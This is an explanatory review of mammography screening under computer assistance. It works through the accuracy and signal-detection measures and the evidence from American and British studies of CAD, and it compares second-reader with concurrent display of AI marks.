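# Radiologists' and Cardiologists' Reading Skill Under Computer Assistance, from Early Mammography CAD to AI-Supported Screening

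## What do screening readers do, and how is their skill measured?

Breast cancer screening offers women without symptoms regular X-rays, called mammograms, to find cancers while they are still small. The people who judge these images, called readers, are radiologists or, in some countries, specially trained radiographers. Since about 2000, many readers have used software that marks suspicious spots on the images. Cardiologists have had a comparable aid for much longer, because the machines that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, have printed a suggested diagnosis on it for decades. The newest mammography software uses deep learning, a form of artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from large numbers of past images. It scores each examination, and some programmes use the score to decide how many people read the images.

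To judge how well people read with computer assistance, and how well they would read if they lost it, one has to know what readers do and what counts as doing it well.

### One examination

In England the National Health Service (NHS) invites women to a first screen between the ages of 50 and 53, then every three years until they turn 71. According to the NHS leaflet *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, a mammographer usually takes two X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side. The four images go to a reader, who should also have the woman's earlier mammograms for comparison.

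*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) analysed 438,484 readings from Norway's screening programme in 2024 and found a median reading time of 25 seconds and a mean of 41, with a minority of slow cases pulling up the mean. At that speed, screen-reading takes up only about 9% of the working time of the country's breast radiologists. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports that readers in an Oslo screening trial took a median of 25 seconds over normal mammograms and 88 seconds over the cancers they caught. They also spent longer on cancers they passed as normal (48 seconds) than on images that were normal (32 seconds). Some misses therefore seem to be errors of decision, in which the reader probably saw something but dismissed it.

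In Norway, two radiologists read every examination independently and score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman, meaning call her back for further tests. Hovda and colleagues report that in 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, 3.2% led to recall and 0.63% led to a diagnosis of cancer. English services have a similar step called arbitration, done by a third reader or a small panel. According to *Breast screening*, the March 2024 guidance for English readers, an arbitrator cannot add to the cancers that the two readers flagged, and can only spare healthy women an unnecessary recall.

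A recalled woman may have a physical examination, more mammograms, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. According to the NHS leaflet, about 4 in every 100 screened women need these tests, and 1 of the 4 has cancer. The other 96 receive a letter with a reassuring result.

Nobody can tell on the day whether those reassuring results were right. A mistake comes to light only if a cancer appears before the next screen is due, one or two years later in most places and three in England. Such a cancer is called an interval cancer, and it does not always mean that someone made a mistake. Reviewers who know where the cancer later appeared find it visible on the earlier mammogram in 20–25% of cases, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. In the rest, the tumour was either hidden in the tissue or still too small to see.

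### Two readers or one

Most European programmes use double reading. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* conditionally recommend it over single reading, based on moderate-certainty evidence. In the United States, radiologists normally read alone.

A second reader can catch cancers that the first passes as normal. Across roughly a million Norwegian screens in *Screening-detected breast cancers*, the two readers disagreed on 5.3%, and those disagreements included 23.6% of the cancers found at screening. The consensus meeting dismissed 40,312 examinations, but 117 interval cancers later appeared among them.

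The two systems also differ in how often they recall women. For digital mammography in American practice between 2011 and 2018, *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Lee, Abraham, Miglioretti and colleagues, 2023) reports a recall rate of 10.3% and 5.3 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations. Norway's recall rate is less than a third of that, and it finds 6.3 cancers per 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because the women differ in age and in how long they wait between screens, but the gap in recall is large, and arbitration is probably part of the reason.

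In double reading, the second read is not always independent of the first. The English software lets services choose whether the second reader sees the first reader's opinion, and even when a service chooses blind reading, paperwork can reveal that opinion. This is presumably why the guidance has English readers judge themselves only on their first reads.

### The accuracy figures, worked through

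In a hypothetical group of 10,000 screened women, 60 have breast cancer. A single reader flags 48 of them and wrongly flags 994 of the 9,940 women without cancer.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged, here 48 out of 60, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free examinations left unflagged, here 8,946 out of 9,940, or 90%. If every flag leads to recall, the cancer detection rate is 4.8 per 1,000 women screened. If all 12 unflagged cancers are diagnosed before the next screen, the interval cancer rate is 1.2 per 1,000.

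At 90% specificity, screening about 10,000 women means recalling 1,042 to find 48 cancers, so fewer than 5% of the recalled women have cancer. Because cancer is rare in screening, each percentage point of specificity represents about 99 healthy women. If an arbitration panel cleared some 700 of the false alarms and kept all 48 cancers, specificity would rise to 97% and recall would fall from 10.4% to 3.4%, roughly the difference between the American and Norwegian recall rates.

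*Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* compared eleven breast screening guidelines. All eleven use the recall rate and ten use the cancer detection rate, but only seven use the interval cancer rate, which takes the longest of the three to collect.

More missed cancers come to light the longer women are followed, so a sensitivity figure means little without its follow-up period. Lee and colleagues counted cancers diagnosed within 12 months and before the next screen, and found a sensitivity of 87.6% and a specificity of 90.2% among American readers. A British evaluation of Google's mammography AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed women for 39 months and put the sensitivity of NHS first readers at 43.7%, with a specificity of 95.2%. The lower sensitivity doesn't mean that British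 readers are half as good as American ones, because 39 months includes the next three-yearly screen, and a tumour that nobody could have seen at the first screen may count as a miss. The comparison group in the Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported screening, which had ordinary double reading, had a sensitivity between these two, at 73.8%, and a specificity of 98.5%, according to figures collected in Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*.

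### Skill and readiness to flag

A reader can raise sensitivity without reading any better, simply by flagging more cases. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions about ambiguous evidence, separates skill from willingness to flag. In its most common form, which *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* sets out for family doctors deciding whom to refer, each case produces some level of suspicion in the reader. Cancers produce more suspicion on average than normal cases do, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The distance between them measures discrimination, the reader's ability to tell cancers from normal cases. The reader flags any case that produces more suspicion than a cut-off, called the criterion. Fear of missing a cancer, fear of needless biopsies and the share of cancers among the cases can all shift the criterion.

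Both follow from the reader's hits and false alarms. The usual measure of discrimination is d-prime:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the reader above, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.1. The criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the same two numbers: −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. A positive c marks a reader who leans towards "normal", a negative one a reader who leans towards "abnormal". (Psychologists often call d-prime "sensitivity", as *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* warns. Here the word keeps its medical meaning.)

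The second column below shows what happens if this reader becomes more cautious about missing cancers and lowers the criterion. The third shows a reader who has improved.

| | The reader above | Same skill, lower criterion | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Cancers flagged, of 60 | 48 | 54 | 54 |
| Healthy women flagged, of 9,940 | 994 | 1,988 | 994 |
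| d′ | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| c | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |

The reader in the second column finds six more cancers and flags 994 more healthy women, about 166 for each extra cancer. That trade-off may or may not be worthwhile, but it is not an improvement in skill. The second and third columns look the same if only cancer detection is counted, so a study of a computer aid that reports only how many more cancers its users found cannot distinguish between these two cases.

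If a reader rates each mammogram on a scale instead of only flagging it, plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal examination. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

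English screening uses a rough version of the same idea. Its audit system plots each reader's cancer detection against their recall rate and divides the chart into quadrants at the national averages. Readers with high detection and high recall, or low detection and low recall, may simply have an unusual criterion, and the guidance suggests that the low-recall group consider recalling more. A shift of criterion would not produce low detection with high recall. The guidance has readers with that pattern review their errors, perhaps sit in with colleagues from the best quadrant, and follow a training package.

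Individual readers' figures are noisy. At six cancers per 1,000 women, a reader who does the 1,500 first reads a year in the March 2024 guidance sees about nine cancers, so one extra miss lowers sensitivity by 11 points. *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate*, from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC), a network of American registries, covers 2007–2013 and includes only readers with at least 30 cancers. Their sensitivity ranged from 80.7% at the 10th percentile to 93.8% at the 90th. They averaged about 70 cancers each, and at that number chance alone would spread equally skilled readers over about ten points. Detecting a modest change in one reader's skill would take years of ordinary screening, which is one reason researchers use test sets, fixed collections of cases with known outcomes and far more cancers than a normal day's screening.

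### Three effects of a computer aid

Computer aids differ in what they show the reader. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which predates deep learning, marks regions of the images for the reader to check. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, a study of ten American radiologists, the software put between 0 and 17 marks on an examination, with a median of 2. Current AI also marks regions, but it scores the whole examination as well. In the MASAI trial, the program gave scores from 1 to 10. Two readers read the examinations that scored 10, and one reader read the rest. An ECG program gives a written interpretation, which the doctor accepts or overrules. As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines suggest AI support for double reading but advise against replacing double reading with AI-supported single reading. Both recommendations are based on evidence of very low certainty.

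Whatever the aid, it can affect reading in three ways, and each needs a different kind of study.

Aided performance is how well the reader and the computer do together. Researchers measure it by having readers judge the same test cases with and without the aid, or by randomising women to aided or ordinary reading and then waiting for interval cancers to appear. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a reader study of the first kind, in which sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79% with AI. Because both rose, d-prime also rose, from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a change of criterion cannot explain the gain.

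Automation bias occurs when a reader, while reading a case, follows the computer although his or her own judgement would have been right. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes two forms of it for automated systems in general. In errors of commission, people act on a wrong prompt, and in errors of omission, they fail to act because the system gave no prompt. Averages can hide both. If a reader using an aid finds six cancers that would have been missed without it, but misses two that would have been found, the study records a gain of four. To detect the two missed cancers, researchers need cases where they know the computer is wrong, often because they made it wrong on purpose, and readings of those same cases without its output. They cannot get this comparison from a screening trial, because nobody records what the reader would have decided alone.

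Lasting loss of unaided skill is a decline in a reader's performance that remains when the computer is off. For example, a reader might find 48 of 60 cancers alone and 52 with software, but only 45 alone after some years of daily use. The programme would still record 52, so its figures would not show the drop. Only a study that measures unaided reading before the software is introduced and again after a long period of use can detect it. The study also needs a comparison group of readers who never had the software, since patients, equipment and workload change over the same years. It must count false alarms too, because otherwise a reader who has only become more reluctant to flag cases will appear to have lost skill.

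Studies of this third kind are scarce. Sánchez cites one before-and-after study, from colonoscopy, in which doctors' unassisted detection of adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. He treats this as only a signal, because other changes over the same period could explain the fall. Surveys are easier to run, but they measure opinion. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports widespread concern about deskilling among the lung specialists it surveyed in ten countries, but it did not test their performance.

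## Did computer-aided detection improve mammography screening?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) probably did not improve mammography screening, at least in the United States, where three large studies compared mammograms read with and without it. Radiologists who used CAD diagnosed more cases of a very early form of breast cancer, but they did not find more invasive cancers in any of the three studies, and in two they raised more false alarms. A British trial had a more favourable result, but it was designed to answer a different question.

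### How CAD spread

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998. In early laboratory studies, researchers ran the software on selected mammograms that contained cancers and counted how many of the cancers it marked. These studies measured whether the software could mark cancers, but not how radiologists would respond to its marks in routine screening, where nearly all marks are false positives.

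Few clinics used CAD until Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65, paid well for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists read less than 5% of American screening mammograms with CAD in 2001. Congress required Medicare to cover CAD that year, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of the screening mammograms of women in Medicare. In the clinics of the BCSC, the network of American registries, digital mammograms read with CAD made up 5% of screening mammograms in 2003 and 83% in 2012.

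In a 2011 editorial, Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas gave several reasons for this popularity (quoted in Yee, 2011, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*). Manufacturers built CAD into their digital mammography machines. Medicare paid $16.50 for each use in 2008. Radiologists found the marks comforting, and a doctor sued over a missed cancer might point out in court that the computer had not marked it either. These reasons could apply even if CAD found no additional cancers.

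### Before and after in American clinics

Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of CAD in everyday practice, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. His team analyzed 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 BCSC clinics in three states. Seven clinics adopted CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare their results with CAD to their earlier results and to those of the 36 clinics that never had it.

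After the seven clinics installed CAD, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and they did about 20% more biopsies. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer detected.

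These figures give a discrimination (d-prime) of 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after, while the criterion fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the change looks like a shift in criterion. However, Fenton's own statistical model, which adjusted for differences between the women, the radiologists and the clinics, gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without, which would mean that discrimination was worse with CAD.

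A return to the average can't fully explain why the seven clinics recalled more women after adopting CAD. Before CAD, they recalled a smaller share of women than the clinics that never adopted it (10.1% against 11.2%), but afterwards they recalled 13.2%, well above the other clinics' 11.2%.

The study caused a stir in the profession, as the headline of AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (2007) suggests. Ferris Hall, who wrote the journal's editorial on it, called the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. He also considered it the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening up to then. However, its evidence on CAD came from seven clinics, all new to the technology and all using the same product.

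Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) therefore repeated the study on a larger scale in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. They used more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women, taken at 90 clinics in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five of the clinics adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. This time they also looked at how advanced the cancers were, since screening is meant to find cancers earlier.

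The false-alarm rate typically rose from 8% before CAD to 9% after. With CAD, radiologists were no better at detecting invasive cancer (cancer that has grown into the surrounding tissue). The adjusted odds ratio for sensitivity to it was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.24), where 1 means no difference. The invasive cancers found with CAD were no smaller, no earlier in stage and no less likely to have reached the lymph nodes.

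According to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011), the odds of finding a cancer were practically the same with and without CAD (an odds ratio of 1.01) after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density, hormone therapy and other differences. The software should therefore not be blamed for the drop in the raw figures, which Yee reproduced, from 3.6 cancers found per 1,000 mammograms before clinics installed CAD to 3.2 after.

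### One reader with CAD against two readers

British researchers were instead interested in whether CAD could replace the second reader. The CADET II trial tested this with 31,057 women at three English centres, and Fiona Gilbert and colleagues reported the results in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008).

The researchers randomised the women in a ratio of 1:1:28 to double reading, one reader with CAD, or both. About 29,000 women had their mammograms read both ways, so the two methods could be compared on the same cancers. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers (87.7%) and one reader with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, so in a group of that size CAD led to roughly 145 extra recalls without finding more cancers.

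Each method caught some cancers that the other missed. With 227 cancers in all, chance could hide a true difference of several percentage points in either direction, so the trial supports only rough equivalence.

Gilbert and colleagues concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to double reading, and that CAD could help readers who work alone. The first conclusion follows from their figures. The trial did not test the second directly, because it had no group of women whose mammograms went to a single reader without CAD. The second can only be inferred: if one reader with CAD does as well as two readers, and two do better than one, then CAD should help a single reader. Studies of American radiologists, who normally read alone, did not find this benefit.

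Fenton told Yee that the gap between trials and practice might be due to how people use the software. Radiologists in a trial follow a protocol, but in a busy clinic they may not use CAD as its designers intended.

### Half a million digital mammograms

Lehman and colleagues tried to address the main weaknesses of the earlier American work. Fenton's studies covered film mammograms, which clinics had to scan before the software could analyse them, and included many radiologists in their first months of using CAD. Lehman's team studied only digital mammograms. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 BCSC facilities read 495,818 of these with CAD and 129,807 without, for a total of 625,625. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3,159 of the women within a year of screening and before any further screening.

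Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that chance could explain. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Unlike Fenton's clinics, these clinics did not recall more women with CAD (8.7%) than without it (9.1%). By 2009 many American radiologists had used the software for years, and perhaps they had learned to ignore most of its marks. That would explain why CAD no longer caused extra false alarms and why it brought no benefit.

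In one analysis, radiologists performed clearly worse with CAD than without it. The researchers estimated ROC curves from the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer, then measured the area under the part of the curve that covered these readers' actual false-alarm rates. The area was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0023).

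Other research of the time gave similar results. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies in which CAD significantly raised recall without significantly raising cancer detection. They also cite a large reader study with digital mammograms in which CAD marks did not affect radiologists' interpretations.

### Thousands of false marks for each extra cancer

To explain why software that can find cancers would fail to help, Lehman and colleagues start with the most favourable claim anyone had made for CAD, a 20% gain in sensitivity, and work through the arithmetic. That figure came from articles by CAD's defenders and from studies such as Freer and Ulissey's (2001), in which radiologists recorded their reading before looking at the software's marks.

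Without CAD, a radiologist finds 4 to 5 cancers per 1,000 women screened. A 20% gain would raise that to 5 to 6, or about one extra cancer. CAD puts several marks on a typical examination, nearly all of them on normal tissue. *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), a Group Health Research Institute press release on the study, gives an average of about three false marks per examination. At two to four per examination, 1,000 examinations would produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

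To catch one overlooked cancer with computer-aided detection, the radiologist has to pick out the mark that shows it and dismiss thousands of similar false marks. If the true gain in sensitivity were 5% instead of 20%, there would be 8,000 to 20,000 false marks for each extra cancer.

A radiologist who dismissed 99 out of every 100 false marks would still recall 20 to 40 healthy women per 1,000 because of the software. That is close to the increase in Fenton's first study, where the seven clinics recalled 31 more women per 1,000 after they installed CAD. But a radiologist who habitually dismisses every mark will also dismiss the useful ones.

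### The radiologists who read both ways

Of the 271 radiologists in Lehman's study, 82 never used CAD, 82 always did, and 107 read some mammograms with it and some without. These 107 read 337,572 examinations with CAD and 45,990 without, and half of them used it for at least 93% of their readings. The study compared each radiologist's readings with CAD to the same radiologist's readings without it, so the result doesn't depend on differences in talent or experience between users and non-users.

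The table compares their results with those of all of Lehman's radiologists and of the seven clinics in Fenton's first study. The d′ values are calculated from the sensitivities and specificities.

| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD | d′ without CAD | d′ with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's first study, seven clinics before and after | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
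| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Lehman and colleagues, the 107 who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The 107 radiologists missed about 10% of cancers when they read alone and about 17% when they read with CAD. After adjustment for age, ethnicity and time since the woman's last mammogram, the odds that they flagged a cancer were about half as high with CAD as without it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Part of this looks like a shift to a stricter criterion, because they also raised slightly fewer false alarms with CAD, but their ability to distinguish cancers from non-cancers (d-prime) also fell.

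No other research on CAD came as close to measuring how habitual users read without it. These radiologists had the software on for most of their working day, yet their sensitivity without it was 89.6%, no lower than the 87.3% for all unaided readings in the study. If years of CAD had weakened their ability to search a mammogram, one would expect a lower figure. Taken at face value, the result suggests that they read worse with the software on but kept their skill at reading without it.

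Lehman herself offered an explanation of this kind in the press release, suggesting that radiologists might be "overly dependent on the technology" and pass over suspicious areas that it had not marked. Such errors of omission would be a form of automation bias. An earlier reader study by Taplin and colleagues gave the idea some support. Its radiologists were less likely to flag certain visible lesions when CAD had not marked them.

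These results cannot establish whether the radiologists had permanently lost any skill, because the study did not measure how well they read before they first used CAD. If their unaided sensitivity had fallen from 93% to 89.6%, the published figures would look the same. The study also leaves unclear how habitually they were using CAD at the time of the unaided readings. Lehman and colleagues say they worked at some sites with CAD and at others without it. But clinics were installing the software throughout the study period, so some unaided readings may date from the months before a radiologist's own clinic installed it. Those readings would not show how well radiologists read alone after coming to depend on CAD. The radiologists who did move between sites stayed in practice at reading alone, so they are a poor guide to colleagues who always use CAD.

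Another problem with using the unaided readings as the yardstick is that they may have been easier. A radiologist who reads with CAD at one clinic and without it at another is reading the mammograms of different women. In the study as a whole, 34% of the examinations without CAD were of Asian or Pacific Islander women, against 7% of those with CAD. Women whose mammograms were read with CAD were also more likely to have had one about a year earlier (73% against 58%). In Fenton's first study, sensitivity was 77% for women whose last mammogram was 9 to 15 months before and 88% when it was 21 to 27 months before, presumably because a longer gap gives a tumour more time to grow large enough to see.

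Lehman's team adjusted for this gap when comparing the 107 radiologists. They did not adjust for breast density, which clinics had not recorded for 40% of all examinations without CAD, although dense tissue makes cancers harder to see. They also concede that some radiologists may have used CAD for the more difficult mammograms, which would make the software appear less accurate than it is.

The comparison also involves few cancers, despite the hundreds of thousands of examinations in the study. If cancers were as common among the 45,990 unaided readings as among all the study's unaided readings, there were about 226, or two per radiologist. The gap between 83.3% and 89.6% then comes to about 14 cancers. The confidence interval barely excludes an odds ratio of 1, and Lehman and colleagues warn that a subgroup finding should be interpreted cautiously. The result is a reason to suspect that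 CAD led some radiologists to miss cancers, but it does not prove it.

### What the defenders of CAD replied

The defenders' first reply to Fenton, that his radiologists were still learning to use the software, has not held up well. It was a reasonable objection in 2007, since the seven clinics had used CAD for only a year and a half on average. But Fenton's team had already left out the first three months at each clinic, which made specificity with CAD look slightly worse. Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and found no difference in any of their measures.

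Another reply was that the studies tested old technology. The clinics in Fenton's first study all used one product, which its manufacturer updated after the study ended in 2002. Fenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that scanning film into a computer can add noise to the image, but they noted small studies in which CAD performed about as well on film as on digital images. Lehman's study used digital mammograms, which answers the objection about film but not the one about software, because a study that waits for cancers to appear will always describe a version some years old. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, accepted that CAD still had design problems but expected it to become more important to radiologists. Berry also hoped that the software would improve, but he wanted it improved through experiments rather than through use on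 millions of women.

The defenders' best evidence is that radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) with CAD. DCIS is a very early form of cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. It often shows up as specks of calcium, which CAD is good at marking. In Fenton's first study, the seven clinics found 1.17 cases per 1,000 mammograms before CAD and 1.57 after. That increase might have been chance, because there were so few cases, but Lehman's team also found more DCIS with CAD, at 1.2 per 1,000 against 0.9 without. Lehman's team reports the same pattern in the Medicare records that Fenton, Xing and colleagues (2013) analysed in *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection*.

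Radiologists found more DCIS with CAD, but their sensitivity for it was no higher (93.2% with CAD, 94.3% without). Follow-up lasted one year, and DCIS that a radiologist overlooks seldom causes symptoms that soon, so it usually isn't counted as a missed cancer. CAD's defenders are therefore right that sensitivity figures do not reflect most of its gain in detecting DCIS.

It is harder to say whether the gain is worth having. Finding DCIS early could save lives when it would have become invasive cancer, but some DCIS would never have caused harm, and those women are treated unnecessarily. If CAD were catching dangerous cancers earlier, there might be some sign of it in the invasive cancers, but there was none in Fenton's 2011 study. In Lehman's study, invasive cancers found within a year of a negative mammogram were no rarer with CAD (0.65 per 1,000 examinations, against 0.55 without). But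 DCIS can take many years to become invasive, so one year of follow-up is too short to show whether removing it prevented any invasive cancers.

### The end of separate payment

Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD in the United States at more than $400 million a year. By 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Diana Miglioretti, the study's senior author, said in the press release that the total was probably a gross underestimate because it used only the Medicare fee. She seems to have been mistaken. By the paper's figures, American radiologists read about 26 million screening mammograms a year with CAD. At $7 each, CAD would cost about $180 million, so the $400 million must already include the higher private fees.

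In an editorial accompanying the paper, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop covering CAD, as Imaging Technology News (2015) reported. Under Kaiser Permanente's payment policy *Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) for Mammography* (2016), which took effect in March 2016, its Washington State health plan no longer reimbursed CAD separately for commercial members.

The separate fee disappeared nationally soon afterwards through a change in billing codes. On 1 January 2017, new mammography codes that included CAD replaced both the old mammography codes and the two codes for CAD, according to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016). Medicare's fees for mammography itself rose the same year (AuntMinnie, *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*). The code that Medicare has used since January 2018 covers a screening mammogram "including CAD when performed" (*Replacement of Mammography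 HCPCS Codes, Waiver of Coinsurance and Deductible*, 2017, a notice from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare), so a clinic bills for the same service whether or not its radiologists use CAD.

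## Should the computer's marks appear during or after the reader's own search?

The makers of early CAD intended radiologists to search each mammogram alone and then look at the marks. Much of today's AI shows its marks from the start. The few direct comparisons, most of them outside mammography, suggest that readers find about as many abnormalities either way and usually finish sooner when the marks are there from the start. But readers leave a record of what they thought without help only when the marks come afterwards. Apparently nobody has tested which order better preserves a reader's skill over the years.

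### After, during or on request

In second-reader mode, the reader opens the examination with the marks hidden, searches all the images, compares them with earlier ones and forms an opinion. The reader then switches on the marks, looks again at each marked spot and decides whether to change that opinion. CAD marks could lead radiologists to add a finding, but radiologists were not supposed to dismiss an area that already worried them because the software had left it unmarked.

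The term "second reader" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In second-reader mode, a person still reads the whole examination and the software only offers a check. *AI as a second reader in mammography*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, uses the term for software that replaces one of the two people in double reading.

In concurrent mode, the marks and often a score are on the screen when the reader opens the examination. The reader searches once, with the marks in view, and gives one opinion.

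A third arrangement shows information only on request. Samulski, Hupse and colleagues built a workstation on which readers could probe any spot in the image (*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, 2010). If the software had found something there, it displayed the finding with a malignancy rating. This helps a reader who is unsure about a spot, but it cannot point out a spot the reader never considered.

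### What regulators cleared

The FDA approved the first mammography CAD for use after the radiologist's initial reading. Newer detection software may be intended for use either after the reader's own search (second-reader) or during it (concurrent), and the manufacturer is expected to test it in the intended mode. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which is nonbinding guidance, describes a study design for each. For second-reader software, readers judge each case unaided and then again as soon as the marks appear, often in the same session. For concurrent software, they judge the cases with and without marks in separate sessions, at least four weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases.

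Both designs compare aided reading with unaided reading. A manufacturer has to show that its software improves readers' performance when they follow the instructions, but the guidance does not require it to test whether the other mode would have worked better. That may be one reason direct comparisons of the two modes are rare.

Regulators have accepted both modes. According to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to American regulation, the FDA authorised the first software for diagnosing lesions on breast MRI in 2017, as a second reader. In 2020 it cleared MammoScreen, an AI program for mammograms, as a concurrent aid. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, reports that companies have validated most commercial chest-imaging programs for one of these two modes, and that no program is licensed to read first with the radiologist only checking its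 results.

### Counting the cancers that CAD added

In second-reader mode, the radiologist gives one opinion on each mammogram before seeing the CAD marks and another after. This makes CAD easy to study, because the difference between the two opinions looks like the effect of the software. Freer and Ulissey used this method in 2001 on 12,860 screening mammograms at a community practice in Texas. With CAD, the radiologists found 49 cancers instead of 41, a gain of 19.5%, and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%, and the share of cancers at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%.

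These figures imply about 20 extra recalls for each extra cancer, against about 157 in Fenton's first study.

Later studies with the same method found smaller gains. Morton, Whaley and colleagues, in *Screening mammograms*, had radiologists at the Mayo Clinic read 21,349 mammograms first without CAD and then with it. Cancer detection rose by about 8% and the recall rate from 9.8% to 10.8%. A pilot study by Joynt, Klein and colleagues tested a noncommercial program on the mammograms of 2,389 patients. At ordinary screening rates, a group of that size contains about a dozen cancers, too few to measure such a gain.

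### An unaided reading with help on the way

The sequential method has an advantage over the studies of American clinics. The same radiologist reads the same mammogram both times, so differences between women or between radiologists cannot distort the result. But the first opinion may not show how the radiologist would read without the software, because someone who knows that marks will appear in a few seconds may search less carefully.

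Suppose that a radiologist finds 48 of 60 cancers without software. When she knows that marks will follow, she searches a little faster and finds 45, then reaches 50 after seeing the marks. A sequential study would compare 45 with 50 and report five more cancers found, a gain of 11%, though she found only two more than without software. If she had found 42 at first and 47 after seeing the marks, the study would still report five more, even though she found one fewer than without software.

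Comparing a reader's findings before and after she sees the computer's marks cannot easily show harm from the software. If the marks may only add findings, her second reading can never catch fewer cancers than her first. A cancer she overlooks but would have found without the software counts as an ordinary miss.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since a radiologist who expects a computer to check her work might search harder than usual. None of these studies measured how carefully the radiologists searched on the first pass, so the size of the bias is unknown. A less careful first search is a plausible reason why sequential studies credited CAD with finding extra cancers while Fenton and Lehman found almost none.

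Separate sessions avoid this particular problem. A reader in the unaided session knows that no marks are coming and has to search accordingly.

### Reading with AI from the start

Early studies of concurrent AI compared reading with and without it in separate sessions. Ridley's *Concurrent use of AI helps radiologists on mammography* describes one published in 2020 by Serena Pacilè of Therapixel, which makes MammoScreen, and her colleagues. Fourteen radiologists read 240 mammograms, half with AI and half without, then read them again four weeks later with the halves swapped. With AI, their average AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.797 and their sensitivity from 65.8% to 69.1%. Specificity hardly changed (72.5% without AI and 73.5% with it), so the gain doesn't seem to come merely from a greater willingness to call mammograms suspicious.

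The AI did not always save time. In the first session, radiologists spent about as long with it as without it on examinations it rated very unlikely to show cancer, and longer with it on those it rated more suspicious.

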